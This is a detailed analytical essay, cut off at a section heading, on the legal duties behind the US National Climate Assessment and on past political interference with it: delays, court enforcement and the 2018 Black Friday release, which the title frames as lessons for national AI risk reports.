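# Political interference with the US National Climate Assessment and what it implies for national AI risk reports

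## The National Climate Assessment and the law that requires it

The National Climate Assessment (NCA) is the United States government's periodic report on climate change and its effects on the country. A 1990 statute, the Global Change Research Act, requires one at least every four years, and the government has published five, the latest (NCA5) in November 2023. Administrations have missed the deadline, released an edition on the Friday after Thanksgiving, dismissed the next edition's authors, taken published editions offline and, in 2026, proposed to amend NCA5. Governments have recently begun to write national reports on the risks of artificial intelligence, and their officials also commission findings that may conflict with their own policy and control how those findings are published. The NCA's history is the longest available test of which legal duties remain effective under that arrangement.

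The same Act created the US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), the interagency programme that produces the assessment. It has 15 members, including NASA and the Smithsonian Institution, and is overseen by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The assessment's authors review published research (NCA5 cites nearly 9,000 works) and do not normally carry out their own. They judge how strong the evidence is and write conclusions for people who could not read it all, using set terms for confidence and likelihood. *Navigating complex waters* (Avery, Crimmins and colleagues, 2025) calls policy neutrality a core value of the programme's reports, which describe risks and responses but recommend no policy. The paper is an insiders' account, since several of its authors worked on NCA5 and one of them, Allison Crimmins, directed it. Its abstract also describes the assessment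 as an effort to "drive climate actions", which sceptics could fairly cite against the claim of neutrality.

Nobody knows precisely who uses the report. USGCRP and OSTP have always intended it for the American public. Some states draw on it for their own climate assessments, and Avery and colleagues mention federal staff who design grant programmes and state officials who plan infrastructure, but these examples don't come from a count of users. USGCRP has never had the money for a formal evaluation, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it hard to survey readers because agencies need White House clearance before they put questions to the public. *Developing a Strategy to Evaluate the National Climate Assessment* (2024), from the chartered but non-governmental National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that the number and types of audiences had grown, which made each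 one harder to identify and reach.

### Section 106, clause by clause

Section 106 of the Act, printed as section 2936 in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets out the whole duty in one sentence and assigns it to "the Council, through the Committee". In 1990 these were the Federal Coordinating Council on Science, Engineering, and Technology and its Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences; the National Science and Technology Council and its Subcommittee on Global Change Research now do the work. The National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017) reprints the full Act, which lists fourteen bodies that must have a seat on the Committee. Eleven are departments and science agencies. The other three are OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Council on Environmental Quality, which are all part of the president's own office.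 Congress thus gave the job to the executive branch rather than to an independent body.

The Council "shall prepare and submit" the assessment to the President and the Congress "not less frequently than every 4 years". It must therefore both write the report and hand it over, and it has no discretion to skip an edition. A Congressional Research Service briefing, *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), lists five editions, published in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 (in two volumes) and 2023. One gap between editions was nine years, and two were about five. The sixth edition is due in 2027, but Crimmins, Avery and colleagues (2025), in *Innovations in the climate assessment development process*, gave 2028 as the expected date. Some delay is therefore normal even when everyone involved wants the report to appear.

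Three numbered clauses then fix the content:

1. The assessment must integrate, evaluate and interpret the programme's findings and discuss "the scientific uncertainties associated with such findings". Critics who want more said about uncertainty have the statute on their side, at least in principle.
2. It must analyse the effects of global change on eight subjects: farming, energy (both its production and its use), transport, land and water, the natural environment, biological diversity, people's health and welfare, and social systems.
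3. It must analyse current trends, "both human-induced and natural", and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

The third clause reflects the science of 1990, when the human role in global change was still an open question. One of the Act's opening findings calls for a better "ability to distinguish human-induced from natural global change". NCA5 calls the human contribution to warming unequivocal, but the Act still requires the assessment to analyse natural trends. Avery and colleagues read the clause as setting two horizons, at 25 and at 100 years, though the wording might also allow a projection that ends somewhere between them.

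In the section, Congress asked for an assessment of "global change", which the Act defines broadly enough to include land productivity, oceans and ecosystems as well as climate. The section omits much of what readers associate with the assessment, including the name "National Climate Assessment", chapters on each region of the country, and the choice of emissions pathways for projections. The statute leaves that choice to whoever prepares the report, and it is the subject of the long argument over RCP8.5, a very high greenhouse-gas pathway that many researchers now judge implausible as a forecast.

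### What the Act leaves open

Section 106 contains nothing about who writes the assessment, what expertise authors need, who selects them or who may dismiss them. The selection method has changed between editions without any change in the law. For the third assessment, according to the U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Government Review Draft Third NCA* (2013), a 60-member federal advisory committee selected the authors, and 44 of its members came from outside the federal government. The fourth and fifth editions used a steering committee of federal officials.

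The section also does not require outsiders to take part, or anyone to review the draft. Congress could have written such rules, because section 104 sets them for a different document, the programme's research plan. It requires consultation with academic, state, industry and environmental groups, a public comment period of at least 60 days, and an evaluation by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies. The best counterargument relies on section 102, which tells the Committee to work with outside groups "to provide for periodic public and peer review of the Program" and to consult the users of its results. A lawyer could argue that this covers the assessment, as the programme's main product. But periodic review of a research programme is different from review of a particular draft, and section 102 sets no date, reviewer or procedure.

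The law also does not require officials to publish the assessment, only to deliver it to the President and the Congress. Section 108 requires them to make research findings available to the Environmental Protection Agency and other federal agencies, but not to the public. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of December 2022 may close part of this gap. *Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act Implementation Guidance* (Young and Halpern, 2023) explains that agencies must send the reports they owe Congress to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which posts them on its GovInfo site. GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* sets the window at 30 to 60 days after submission to Congress. The duty took effect on 16 October 2023, four weeks before NCA5 came out, with what Federal News Network called "very large exceptions". The assessment seems to be the kind of report the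 2022 law covers, although that law refers to agencies and an interagency council submits the assessment. In any case, the duty applies only once Congress receives a report, so an edition that officials never submit does not reach GovInfo.

Section 105 requires agencies to coordinate their budget requests but appropriates no money, and USGCRP has no central budget. Its member agencies reported about $4 billion of related research in 2023, but they control those funds themselves. The office that coordinates the assessment is tiny by comparison, with $8.1 million in fiscal year 2020 and, in August 2022, three employees on loan from agencies and 25 contractors. A consultancy contract managed through NASA supported the office, so an administration could halt the work by ending that one contract.

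The Act sets no penalty for a late or missing assessment and assigns no official to enforce the deadline, though in 2007 a federal court ordered the government to produce an overdue edition. The Act also has no rule on revising an edition after submission, which matters for the 2026 proposal to amend NCA5.

Whoever controls the assessment can use this discretion. NCA5's steering committee used it to add a chapter on social systems and justice. An undated draft, the *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process*, would use it in the opposite direction, through a new rule that states that it complies with the 1990 Act and calls for "realistic future emissions scenarios" in place of RCP8.5. The text of section 106 does not rule out either change.

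### The Information Quality Act and other general laws

Other statutes, none written with climate in mind, supply some of what the 1990 Act lacks. The most important is the Information Quality Act of 2000, under which agencies must verify the quality, utility, objectivity and integrity of what they publish. OMB issued a bulletin under that Act with detailed rules for peer review. The NCA is designated a "highly influential scientific assessment" under the bulletin, a category for reports that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies.

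According to *Implementation of Federal Guidelines and Best Practices for Highly Influential Scientific Assessments* (Crimmins, Lamb and colleagues, 2024), an agency producing a highly influential scientific assessment must announce a peer-review plan, consider the reviewers' expertise and balance, and keep them independent of the sponsoring agency. It must also publish the reviewers' names, instructions and report, along with its own response. The agency has to seek public comment on the draft only "whenever feasible and appropriate".

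Crimmins and colleagues describe these standards as "required by law", but the law requires them only indirectly, through an OMB bulletin. OMB's director called the bulletin "government-wide guidance" in his covering memo, *M-05-03, Peer Review* (Bolten, 2004), and most of it applied from June 2005 (Federal Register, 2005). Agencies have broad discretion over which form of review to use, according to the EPA's *Office of Management and Budget's Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* says OMB kept significant authority to decide what counts as highly influential and to approve alternative procedures. That report describes the revised draft, which OMB finalised with what it called minor changes. The strongest protection for the assessment's quality is therefore a document that the president's budget office wrote, interprets and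 could presumably rewrite without a vote in Congress.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside groups that advise the government to be balanced and to meet in the open. According to Avery and colleagues, it also stops agencies from taking "consensus advice" from groups that mix federal and non-federal members. A broad assessment needs such mixed groups, and the third edition dealt with the restriction by using a chartered advisory committee. In NCA5, each chapter had one federal coordinating lead author, and only that person could hand the team's text to the government. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires documentation of the data behind figures, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the public request the files.

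### How NCA5 came about

The fifth edition involved 14 steering-committee members, about 500 authors, 260 technical contributors, 41 review editors, 18 peer reviewers and more than 40 staff. Crimmins and colleagues mark a few of the steps below as not required by the federal rules, including the request for technical inputs and the replies to public comments. The basis for the other steps comes from the text of the laws.

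| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Federal Steering Committee begins work | Custom |
| July 2020 | Public comment on the draft prospectus | Custom |
| October 2020 | Call for authors and technical inputs; notice of planned public events | Calls: custom. Notice: general law |
| January–February 2022 | Public comment on chapter outlines; 34 online workshops | Custom |
| June 2022 | Call for review editors | Custom |
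| November 2022 | Third draft goes to the public and to a National Academies committee | Peer review: Information Quality Act bulletin. Choice of the National Academies: custom. Public comment: the bulletin, where feasible |
| March 2023 | National Academies publish their review | Information Quality Act bulletin |
| 2023 | Authors reply to all comments | Response to peer reviewers: the bulletin. Replies to the public: custom |
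| 2023 | Agencies review the fourth draft; the Subcommittee clears the fifth | Committee's role: 1990 Act. Number of rounds: custom |
| 14 November 2023 | OSTP delivers the report to the President and the Congress | 1990 Act |
| 14 November 2023 | Website opens, with quality certificate and figure data | Website: custom. Certificate and data: Information Quality Act and Evidence Act |

The steering committee, with one representative from each member agency, picked a federal coordinating author for each chapter. That author recommended a chapter lead for the committee's approval, and the lead assembled the team. Leads had to consider people who had come forward through the public call but could also choose others. *Assessment Development Process* (Avery, Crimmins and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also had to weigh discipline, location, career stage, race, ethnicity and gender. Each chapter's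 authors agreed its main conclusions by consensus. Technical contributors supplied particular pieces of a chapter but took no part in agreeing its conclusions.

The workshops on the chapter outlines drew more than 7,000 registrations and about 2,800 participants, some of whom persuaded authors to change the topics they covered. The third draft received heavier scrutiny. The public could comment on it from 7 November 2022 to 27 January 2023. The National Academies committee began its review the day the comment period opened, so it did not see the public's comments on that draft. The committee's report, *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023), did not cover the unfinished glossary or any figure without copyright clearance by late January. A second independent panel reviewed the report before publication. Authors then answered the reviewers line by line, and the review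 editors certified in writing that each team had considered every comment. Edits continued after that. According to NCICS's *NCA5 Author Responses to NASEM*, several more rounds of review followed the replies, and only federal agencies saw the text in those rounds.

The *NCA5 Critique Report Draft* (2025), dated 18 July, argues that the National Academies' review missed fundamental flaws, that the assessment's authors ignored some of the improvements it did recommend, and that the result leans on extreme scenarios and "skews toward excessive climate risk". The charge about ignored recommendations is the easiest to test, because USGCRP published both the review and the replies. Not adopting a recommendation breaks no rule, since the bulletin requires a public response to reviewers but lets authors disagree with them. The authors' own guidance gives some support to the charge about risk. Since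 the fourth edition, USGCRP has encouraged authors to start with what people value and to focus on potentially serious consequences. This suits readers who have to plan for bad outcomes, but it can give a darker picture than a survey of the most likely ones. The 1990 Act neither requires nor forbids this approach.

USGCRP barred political appointees and all staff of the Executive Office of the President from writing, reviewing or clearing NCA5, and only the director dealt with the White House. This separation was probably the most important safeguard in the process, but it had the weakest legal basis. It rested on scientific-integrity policies that the executive branch adopts for itself, and the 1990 Act gives three White House offices seats on the committee through which the Council prepares the report.

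NCA5 was also the first edition whose official version, the one that went to Congress, was a website instead of a printed report. Readers gained links from each figure to its data and better access for people with disabilities, but the official text was now at a web address the executive branch controlled. Two other choices help protect the report. The authors gave up their intellectual property, so anyone may copy and republish it, and a technical unit staffed mainly from a North Carolina research institute keeps every draft. The website also invited readers to report errors, and staff logged each correction in a public file, so a change to a published assessment is not unusual in itself.

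### Forms of interference

Interference, as a term for what has happened to the assessment, covers steps by political officials that change whether, when, from whom or in what words it reaches its readers. It does not presume a bad motive. An administration may sincerely believe that an edition is wrong, and may be right about parts of it. Six forms recur:

- Delay means that officials let the four-year deadline pass, or stop work so that it will. This is the one form that section 106 plainly forbids, although a report can also run late for dull reasons.
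- Timing of release means that officials pick a moment when few people will notice. The Act sets an outer limit and leaves the day to them.
- Dismissal of authors means that officials remove the people writing an edition before they finish. Neither the Act nor the peer-review bulletin gives authors any tenure.
- Substitution of authors means that officials hand the work, or a rival version of it, to people they have picked outside the usual process. Here the Federal Advisory Committee Act can apply, if the new group is an outside one.
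- Alteration of text means that officials change findings, before or after publication, by some route other than scientific review or the correction of errors. Public drafts and comment files make this easier to detect, and the Information Quality Act gives some ground for objecting to it.
- Removal from public view means that officials take a published edition offline. The 1990 Act is no obstacle, because its duty ends once the President and the Congress have the report.

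## The deadline missed in 2004 and the court order of 2007

In November 2004 the George W. Bush administration missed the four-year deadline for a second assessment. It published one in May 2008, after three environmental groups sued and a federal judge ordered it to comply. The case is the best evidence on whether courts can enforce section 106. Opponents of the first assessment had already gone to court twice to have it declared unlawful.

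### The suits against the first assessment

The first assessment, *Climate Change Impacts on the United States*, came out on 31 October 2000. An advisory committee chartered by the National Science Foundation under the Federal Advisory Committee Act wrote it. Four weeks before publication, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington policy institute that campaigns against regulation, sued with three other groups, three Republican members of Congress and one individual. According to CEI's *Administration Sued Over National Assessment*, they wanted the court to declare that the government had produced the report unlawfully. CEI withdrew the suit in 2001, after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy assured it in writing that the assessment's conclusions were "not policy positions or official statements of the U.S. government".

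The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) challenged the assessment again in 2003, this time under the Information Quality Act, then often called the Data Quality Act. Its *Complaint for Declarative Relief* (2003) alleges that the assessment relied on two climate models that gave opposite changes in rainfall for nine of 18 regions, with North Dakota becoming a swamp in one and a desert in the other. It also alleges that the models reproduced ten-year average temperatures over the United States no better than a table of random numbers, and that the assessment's authors knew this before they published.

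No court tested these claims, and CEI conceded in its complaint that the authors found the models usable for global temperatures over longer periods. But disagreement between models is a real weakness in a report about regions. CEI could also quote a warning from the Hadley Centre, the British institute that built one of the two models, that global models miss regional detail where coasts and mountains shape the weather.

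OSTP refused CEI's petition in April 2003 without addressing the science. It said that its own quality guidelines excluded "reports of advisory committees" and that it had never adopted the assessment's contents as its own, according to correspondence that the Council on Environmental Quality (2003) sent to Senator Joseph Lieberman. This position was awkward because the government had sent the report to Congress as the one the 1990 Act requires. CEI also contradicted itself when it appealed on 5 May 2003. Its appeal argued that the assessment was a government document, but on the same day its president signed a letter to a House committee chairman denying that it was "a United States Government report".

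CEI sued on 6 August 2003, and critics soon suspected the White House of inviting the suit. They pointed to a June 2002 email in which a CEI employee thanked the chief of staff of the Council on Environmental Quality for calling to ask for help. The council replied that the call had concerned a different climate report, and that in the same email the employee had threatened to "drive a wedge" between the president and his officials. The email does not establish collusion, and an administration that wanted the assessment withdrawn could simply have granted the petition. Suits of this kind are still a fair worry, because an administration that dislikes a report has little reason to defend it well.

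The two sides settled on 6 November, according to *First Data Quality Lawsuit Filed* (Moulton, 2003). OSTP kept the assessment online but posted a notice that it was not "subjected to OSTP's Information Quality Act Guidelines". The settlement left open whether courts can enforce the Information Quality Act. CEI had used a law about information quality to get an official disclaimer on a published assessment without having to prove any error in it. OSTP's reason for refusing the petition would be hard to reuse for NCA5, which had no advisory committee and which the government certified under the Act.

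### Twenty-one reports in place of one

In 2002 the president created the Climate Change Science Program, led by James Mahoney, an assistant secretary of commerce, which took over the duty to produce the second assessment. The programme's July 2003 plan replaced the single assessment with 21 shorter reports on separate topics.

Senators John McCain and John Kerry asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this plan complied with the law. GAO's *Climate Change Assessment* (2005) concluded that the plan did not meet the law's deadline and might not meet its content requirements. The programme had scheduled the last reports for September 2007, about seven years after the first assessment. Nine reports were due by September 2005, but in February of that year only one had a specific timeline, and the programme had not yet published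 a prospectus for five of the nine.

GAO found that the programme had no explicit plan for covering the eight subjects listed in section 106. The National Academies had made the same complaint a year earlier and noted that none of the 21 reports explicitly addressed the nation's water supply. The programme also had no plans to combine the findings in one volume.

Mahoney gave GAO three reasons for the delay. Officials had underestimated the work, he had been severely ill for most of a year, and lawyers had spent a long time on the guidelines for the reports, partly to work out how to comply with the Information Quality Act and the budget office's rules on peer review. The Act, which CEI was using against the first assessment, therefore also helped delay the second. None of these reasons is political, and GAO did not report that anyone had held back the assessment to suppress its findings,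 though it was examining the plan's schedule and content rather than the motives behind it.

GAO also accepted one of the administration's arguments, that four years might be too short. Federal spending on climate research had roughly doubled since 1991, to about $2 billion, so there was far more work to review. GAO advised the programme to ask Congress for an extension if it couldn't meet a deadline. Mahoney agreed to do so "if necessary", but the government cited no extension in court two years later.

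### The record of release dates

The Commerce Department's reply to GAO criticized the Clinton administration, saying that the first assessment had taken "nearly a decade" to appear and that some of its detailed reports came out as late as 2003. The release dates confirm this and show that later administrations were late too. Times in the table are in calendar months, and the time for the first edition is measured from the signing of the Act in November 1990.

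| Edition | Released | President | Time since the previous edition | Overrun against four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2000 | Clinton | 9 years 11 months (since the Act) | 5 years 11 months |
| Court-ordered report | May 2008 | G. W. Bush | 7 years 7 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Second | June 2009 | Obama | 1 year 1 month | None |
| Third | May 2014 | Obama | 4 years 11 months | 11 months |
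| Fourth, first volume | November 2017 | Trump | 3 years 6 months | None |
| Fourth, second volume | November 2018 | Trump | 4 years 6 months (since the third) | 6 months |
| Fifth | November 2023 | Biden | 5 years | 1 year |

The Congressional Research Service leaves the 2008 report out of its list of editions. Without it, the gap between the first and second editions is eight years and eight months, and every numbered edition is late unless the first volume of the fourth counts as a full assessment. MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* mentions late publication only under "previous Republican administrations", but delays were not limited to them. The third edition is the clearest counterexample, because it was 11 months late and its whole interval fell within the Obama presidency. Responsibility for the other delays is harder to assign. For instance, work on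 the fifth edition began under Trump and finished a year late under Biden.

An overrun of six to twelve months is therefore poor evidence of interference on its own. The Bush administration's delay differed because it was longer and because the administration had no single assessment in preparation in November 2004. Frequent lateness also weakens the law, because when administrations that support the assessment miss the deadline by a year and nobody objects, a hostile one can delay for a year before its conduct looks unusual.

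### *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*

In 2006 the Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued the acting director of the Climate Change Science Program, William Brennan, along with OSTP and its director. They asked the court to make the government produce two overdue documents, the assessment and the programme's research plan. The Act requires officials to revise the plan every three years, and a revision had been due in July 2006. Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong ruled for the groups on 21 August 2007.

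The government's main defence was that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, which means that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury that a ruling would probably repair. The 1990 Act has no clause that allows citizens to sue, and the government argued that Congress should judge whether it had received its reports. Armstrong considered two kinds of injury in the *Order* (2007) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

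The plaintiffs first claimed that they had been denied information the law entitled them to. This claim failed for the assessment because the Act requires officials to submit it only to the President and the Congress. The plaintiffs pointed out that the programme had promised in its own guidelines to hold a public comment period of at least 45 days on each report. Armstrong agreed that the promise was unambiguous but held that she couldn't enforce it because the programme had never made the guidelines through formal rule-making. Most of the public steps that USGCRP later followed by custom for NCA5 would probably be unenforceable for the same reason.

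Their other claim was that they had lost a chance to take part, and here they won by an indirect route:

1. Section 104 of the Act gives the public a right to comment on the research plan.
2. The programme carries out its research under that plan.
3. Section 106 requires the assessment to integrate the programme's findings.
4. People who never get to comment on the plan therefore also lose some influence over the assessment.

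The government called this link too weak, since Congress decides which research to fund and might ignore the plan. Armstrong replied that the law guaranteed the public a chance to comment but did not guarantee that anyone would adopt the comments. The plaintiffs also had to show that better planning might protect their own interests. Their members included a professor who studied coral reefs off Florida, a researcher who studied seabirds on the Farallon Islands, and a landowner whose California property was exposed to wildfire.

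The plaintiffs' argument depended on the research plan also being late. If the administration had held its comment period and published the plan on time, the plaintiffs would not have had the procedural injury that supported their claim to the assessment. A future administration could exploit this by keeping its research plan up to date and withholding only the assessment. Armstrong was also the first judge to consider the question, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

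Once the plaintiffs had standing, the rest of their case was easier. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 2004 the Supreme Court had limited this to specific steps that an agency is required to take. The government argued that its discretion over how to comply with the 1990 Act included discretion over when. Armstrong answered that "the defendants are wrong" and that Congress had given them no discretion over timing.

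The government also cited two appeals-court decisions in which judges had refused to review reports to Congress. Armstrong said those cases were different because their plaintiffs had complained about inadequate reports, whereas here there was no report.

Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee had asked to join the case, arguing that members of Congress are entitled to a report the law requires officials to send to Congress. Armstrong turned them down because the injury was to Congress as a whole and neither house had authorised them to sue. She told them instead to use the powers they had, by pressing for hearings, subpoenas and conditions on funding, or by trying to amend the Act so that citizens could sue and the public had a right to the assessment.

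Armstrong ordered the government to publish a summary of the research plan by 1 March 2008, to submit the plan itself within 90 days of that, and to produce the assessment by 31 May. She based the May deadline partly on the government's statement that it would finish the necessary reports by the end of 2007. She kept the case open so that she could enforce the order (Armstrong, 2007, *Final Judgment*).

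The court order led the administration to publish the assessment in May 2008, about three and a half years after the November 2004 deadline, though MPR News calls it four years late. Early in 2008, the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group that campaigned on the plaintiffs' side, wrote that the administration was "scrambling" to finish two documents it had not intended to produce that year.

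### The limits of the order

Armstrong could order officials to produce a report by a set date because the Act states an interval in years, and anyone can check whether they have kept to it. She had no comparable standard for the report's contents. Under the appeals-court decisions that she distinguished, a judge cannot review whether a report to Congress is good enough, so a short or evasive assessment delivered on 31 May would probably have ended the case. Congress would then have had to deal with GAO's doubts about the eight subjects.

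Armstrong also did not decide what form the assessment should take. The plaintiffs disliked the plan for 21 separate reports but had not asked for a single volume, and she noted that Congress had not required one. She objected only to spreading the reports over several years, because that missed the deadline.

The order also did nothing for readers outside government. Armstrong found no public right to the assessment, so she had no ground to tell officials to put it online, announce it or keep it available. A more recent case suggests that courts are still reluctant to require public access. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a suit over climate data that the Trump administration had removed from government webpages. Clark (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit over feds' climate data erasure* that the judge found the groups that sued could still get the underlying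 data elsewhere and had not shown an injury.

Even the deadline took a long time to enforce. The plaintiffs sued about two years after it passed, the judge took most of another year to rule, and the government then had nine months to comply. When the assessment appeared, the administration required to produce it had less than eight months left in office.

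## The Fourth Assessment, released on Black Friday in 2018

Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, became president while the fourth assessment (NCA4) was being written. His administration published both volumes without a court order and with their findings intact, in November 2017 and November 2018. It released the second on the afternoon of Black Friday, the day after Thanksgiving. By then a political appointee had pressed for changes to the summary, and officials had met in the White House Situation Room to discuss withholding the report.

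### Volume one and its public drafts

The first volume, the *Climate Science Special Report*, covers the physical science. It concludes that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had said on television in March 2017 that he would not call human activity a primary contributor to the warming.

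The authors submitted a 669-page version to the administration for final approval in late June 2017, and in August someone involved gave a copy to the New York Times. According to ProPublica's *Trump has broad power to block climate change report*, people who followed the report closely thought the leaker mainly wanted to make the report harder to suppress or water down. Administration officials and Republican lawmakers accused the leaker and the journalists of inventing a dispute, since the report was going through normal review. They had a point, because drafts with the same basic conclusions had been online since January.

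The administration could still have stopped the assessment. Nicky Sundt, who had managed communications for the USGCRP under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that the interagency subcommittee in charge worked by consensus, so any one agency could block approval. Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute, which campaigns for smaller government, suggested that Trump could repeat the Bush-era delays. If there had to be a new edition, Michaels wanted a "red team" of critics to challenge its conclusions. Steven Koonin, an Energy Department undersecretary under Obama, also favoured a red team. He argued that authors can tilt a report through the papers they include and how they phrase findings, especially in the summary, which is all most people read. For instance, they could use the same data to report either low confidence that hurricanes are increasing or high confidence that they are not.

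Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who often testified for Republicans in Congress, thought fears of suppression were misplaced because the text was already public. He also credited the transparency rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but that seems doubtful because federal officials ran the fourth edition and the administration let the assessment's outside advisory committee lapse in 2017. His main argument doesn't depend on that law, however. John Holdren, Obama's former science adviser, gave a similar explanation when the volume came out unaltered in November. Common Dreams' *Why did Trump release report confirming climate change real* (2017) quotes an interview in which he said that blocking the report would do more harm than releasing it.

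### The release on 23 November 2018

The people who wrote the second volume, which covers the effects of climate change on the United States, expected to present it in December at an American Geophysical Union conference in Washington. *White House plays down climate report's alarming findings* (Waldman, 2018) reports that the release surprised even authors, several of whom said the administration had rushed it out weeks early. The public had about two days' notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration to release climate report on day hardly anyone will see it* gave the time as 2 p.m. on Friday. Its reporter could not immediately reach the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the assessment, to ask about the timing.

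NOAA announced the report on its website, but the EPA and NOAA's parent, the Commerce Department, did not. Government Executive's *Trump Administration Quietly Releases Intact 13-Agency Climate Change Report* quotes Rachel Licker of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, who had expected the report around 7 December. The agency scientists she spoke to did not know how or why the date had changed.

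A White House spokesperson later pointed out that the day after Thanksgiving is a federal working day and that agencies often do business around holidays, but this doesn't explain why officials brought the date forward. The edition was already six months overdue and the early release shortened the delay, so the complaint is only about how many people would notice. The release also came before a United Nations climate conference that opened in Poland in early December. Gaulkin (2018), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubted that the conference explained the timing, and noted that the release gave other countries' delegates time to read the report and cite it against the American negotiators.

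The volume ran to 1,656 pages, and more than 300 experts contributed. Its main findings included these:

- Average temperatures in the contiguous United States had risen by 1.8°F since the start of the 20th century. The authors projected a rise of 3 to 12°F by the end of the 21st, depending on emissions.
- Wildfires between 1984 and 2015 burned twice the area that they would have burned without climate change. Trump and his interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, had just blamed forest management for a California fire that killed more than 80 people.
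- Losses to the economy could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2100 under the higher of the two main emissions scenarios.

### The claim about the most extreme scenario

Trump said at first that he had read some of the report and that it was "fine". When reporters pressed him about the economic losses, he said "I don't believe it", according to AIP's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at National Climate Assessment*. Lindsay Walters, a White House spokeswoman, said the report was "largely based on the most extreme scenario", which assumed little new technology and a fast-growing population. The press secretary, Sarah Sanders, said it was "not based on facts".

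The scenario is RCP8.5, in which the Earth would by 2100 be gaining 8.5 watts per square metre more energy than before industrialisation. FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Distorts the Facts On Climate Report* (2018) rated the White House claim false, because most of the report pairs RCP8.5 with the lower RCP4.5 and some of it also uses RCP2.6. Many of the report's findings concern changes that have already happened, so they don't depend on any scenario. Katharine Hayhoe, who wrote the chapter on scenarios, also called the claim false.

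The officials were wrong about the report as a whole but had a better case on some of its parts. RCP8.5 is the highest of the four pathways that climate modellers most often used, so "most extreme" is a fair description of its place among them. But the first volume states that RCP8.5 was not intended as an upper limit on possible emissions, and Hayhoe and Richard Moss, who helped design the pathways, told FactCheck.org that it was inaccurate to call it the worst case. The loss figure that drew the most attention came from this scenario. The assessment also states that it did not judge whether the social and economic assumptions behind the scenarios were feasible. Zinke's complaint that there "should be more probability" therefore identified a real gap for readers who want to know what is likely. Moss said that the pathways are "what-if exercises" and that people who assess risk need to study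 outcomes that are improbable but very damaging. The assessment defended RCP8.5 partly on the ground that recent emissions were consistent with it. That argument has since weakened, and it came up again in the 2026 dispute over the fifth edition.

Andrew Wheeler, the EPA's acting head, made the weakest of the administration's arguments. He said he didn't know it for a fact but "wouldn't be surprised" if the Obama administration had told the authors to look at the worst case. The EPA announced the same day that the Obama administration had done so, citing a USGCRP memo from May 2015. The memo is public, the report cites it, and it recommends both RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 for consistency with earlier assessments. Wheeler also argued that both scenarios understate innovation, a more serious point that didn't depend on anyone having interfered.

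### What officials tried to do before the release

*How Trump tried, but largely failed, to derail America's top climate report*, a New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, draws on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials and others who knew the process. People involved told the Times that in the summer of 2018 Stuart Levenbach, a political appointee who was NOAA's chief of staff, pressed the scientists to tone down the summary. Levenbach said he only wanted it to be clearer about its assumptions on future emissions. Career staff refused to make the changes.

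Virginia Burkett, a climate scientist at the US Geological Survey who chaired the committee that leads the USGCRP, gives a different account. In *Virginia Burkett Statement July 25 2024*, she says that NOAA's political appointees proposed last-minute changes that would have "drastically misrepresented" the authors' work, and that she led the agencies that stopped them. She says that the Survey's director then told her she had become a "target" because the interior secretary and the White House were displeased, and that she lost the chair within a year. She made these allegations in a whistleblower complaint, which investigators had not resolved as of March 2025.

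None of these accounts quotes the wording Levenbach wanted, so an outsider cannot tell whether it would have clarified or weakened the summary. A request to state the emissions assumptions next to the loss figures would have been reasonable. But Scientific American's *Trump Official Who Tried to Downplay Major Climate Report Now Will Oversee It* (2025) includes accounts from two other scientists of something closer to obstruction. Don Wuebbles, who worked on every edition, said Levenbach demanded to see research the report already cited, to slow it down "so it never comes out". Craig McLean, then a senior NOAA scientist, said NOAA refused to approve the report until Burkett stepped in. An official at the White House budget office (OMB), where Levenbach now works, called the scientists' concerns "fake news". OMB's spokeswoman did not deny that he had tried to alter the report but said it was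 "riddled with the worst case scenario".

*Trump team takes aim at crown jewel of US climate research* (Waldman, 2025) includes an account of the 2018 Situation Room meeting from Olivia Troye, then a White House homeland security adviser. Participants suggested refusing to release the report, firing the scientists who worked on it, or producing their own version. Russell Vought, who ran OMB during Trump's first term and runs it again now, was among those who wanted to withhold it. John Bolton, the national security adviser, chaired the meeting and reminded the others that Congress had required the report. He confirmed his position on the record: "if you don't like congressional mandates, get the statute repealed".

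Troye and Bolton had both become public critics of Trump before they gave these interviews, so their accounts call for some caution. Bolton, however, had no particular sympathy for the assessment, and so had little reason to exaggerate the force of a law that protected it. In 2019, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Benicia Independent, he backed a plan for a panel to review the government's climate conclusions. The plan came from William Happer, a physicist on his staff who disputes mainstream climate science.

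Observers outside government noticed none of this at the time. Schwarber and Thomas, two policy analysts at the American Institute of Physics, wrote soon after the release that there were no indications of interference in the report's production. Licker said much the same. Outsiders could use the public drafts to look for changes that officials had made, but not to find changes that staff had refused to make. Accounts of the pressure emerged only two to six years later.

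### Why the text came out unaltered

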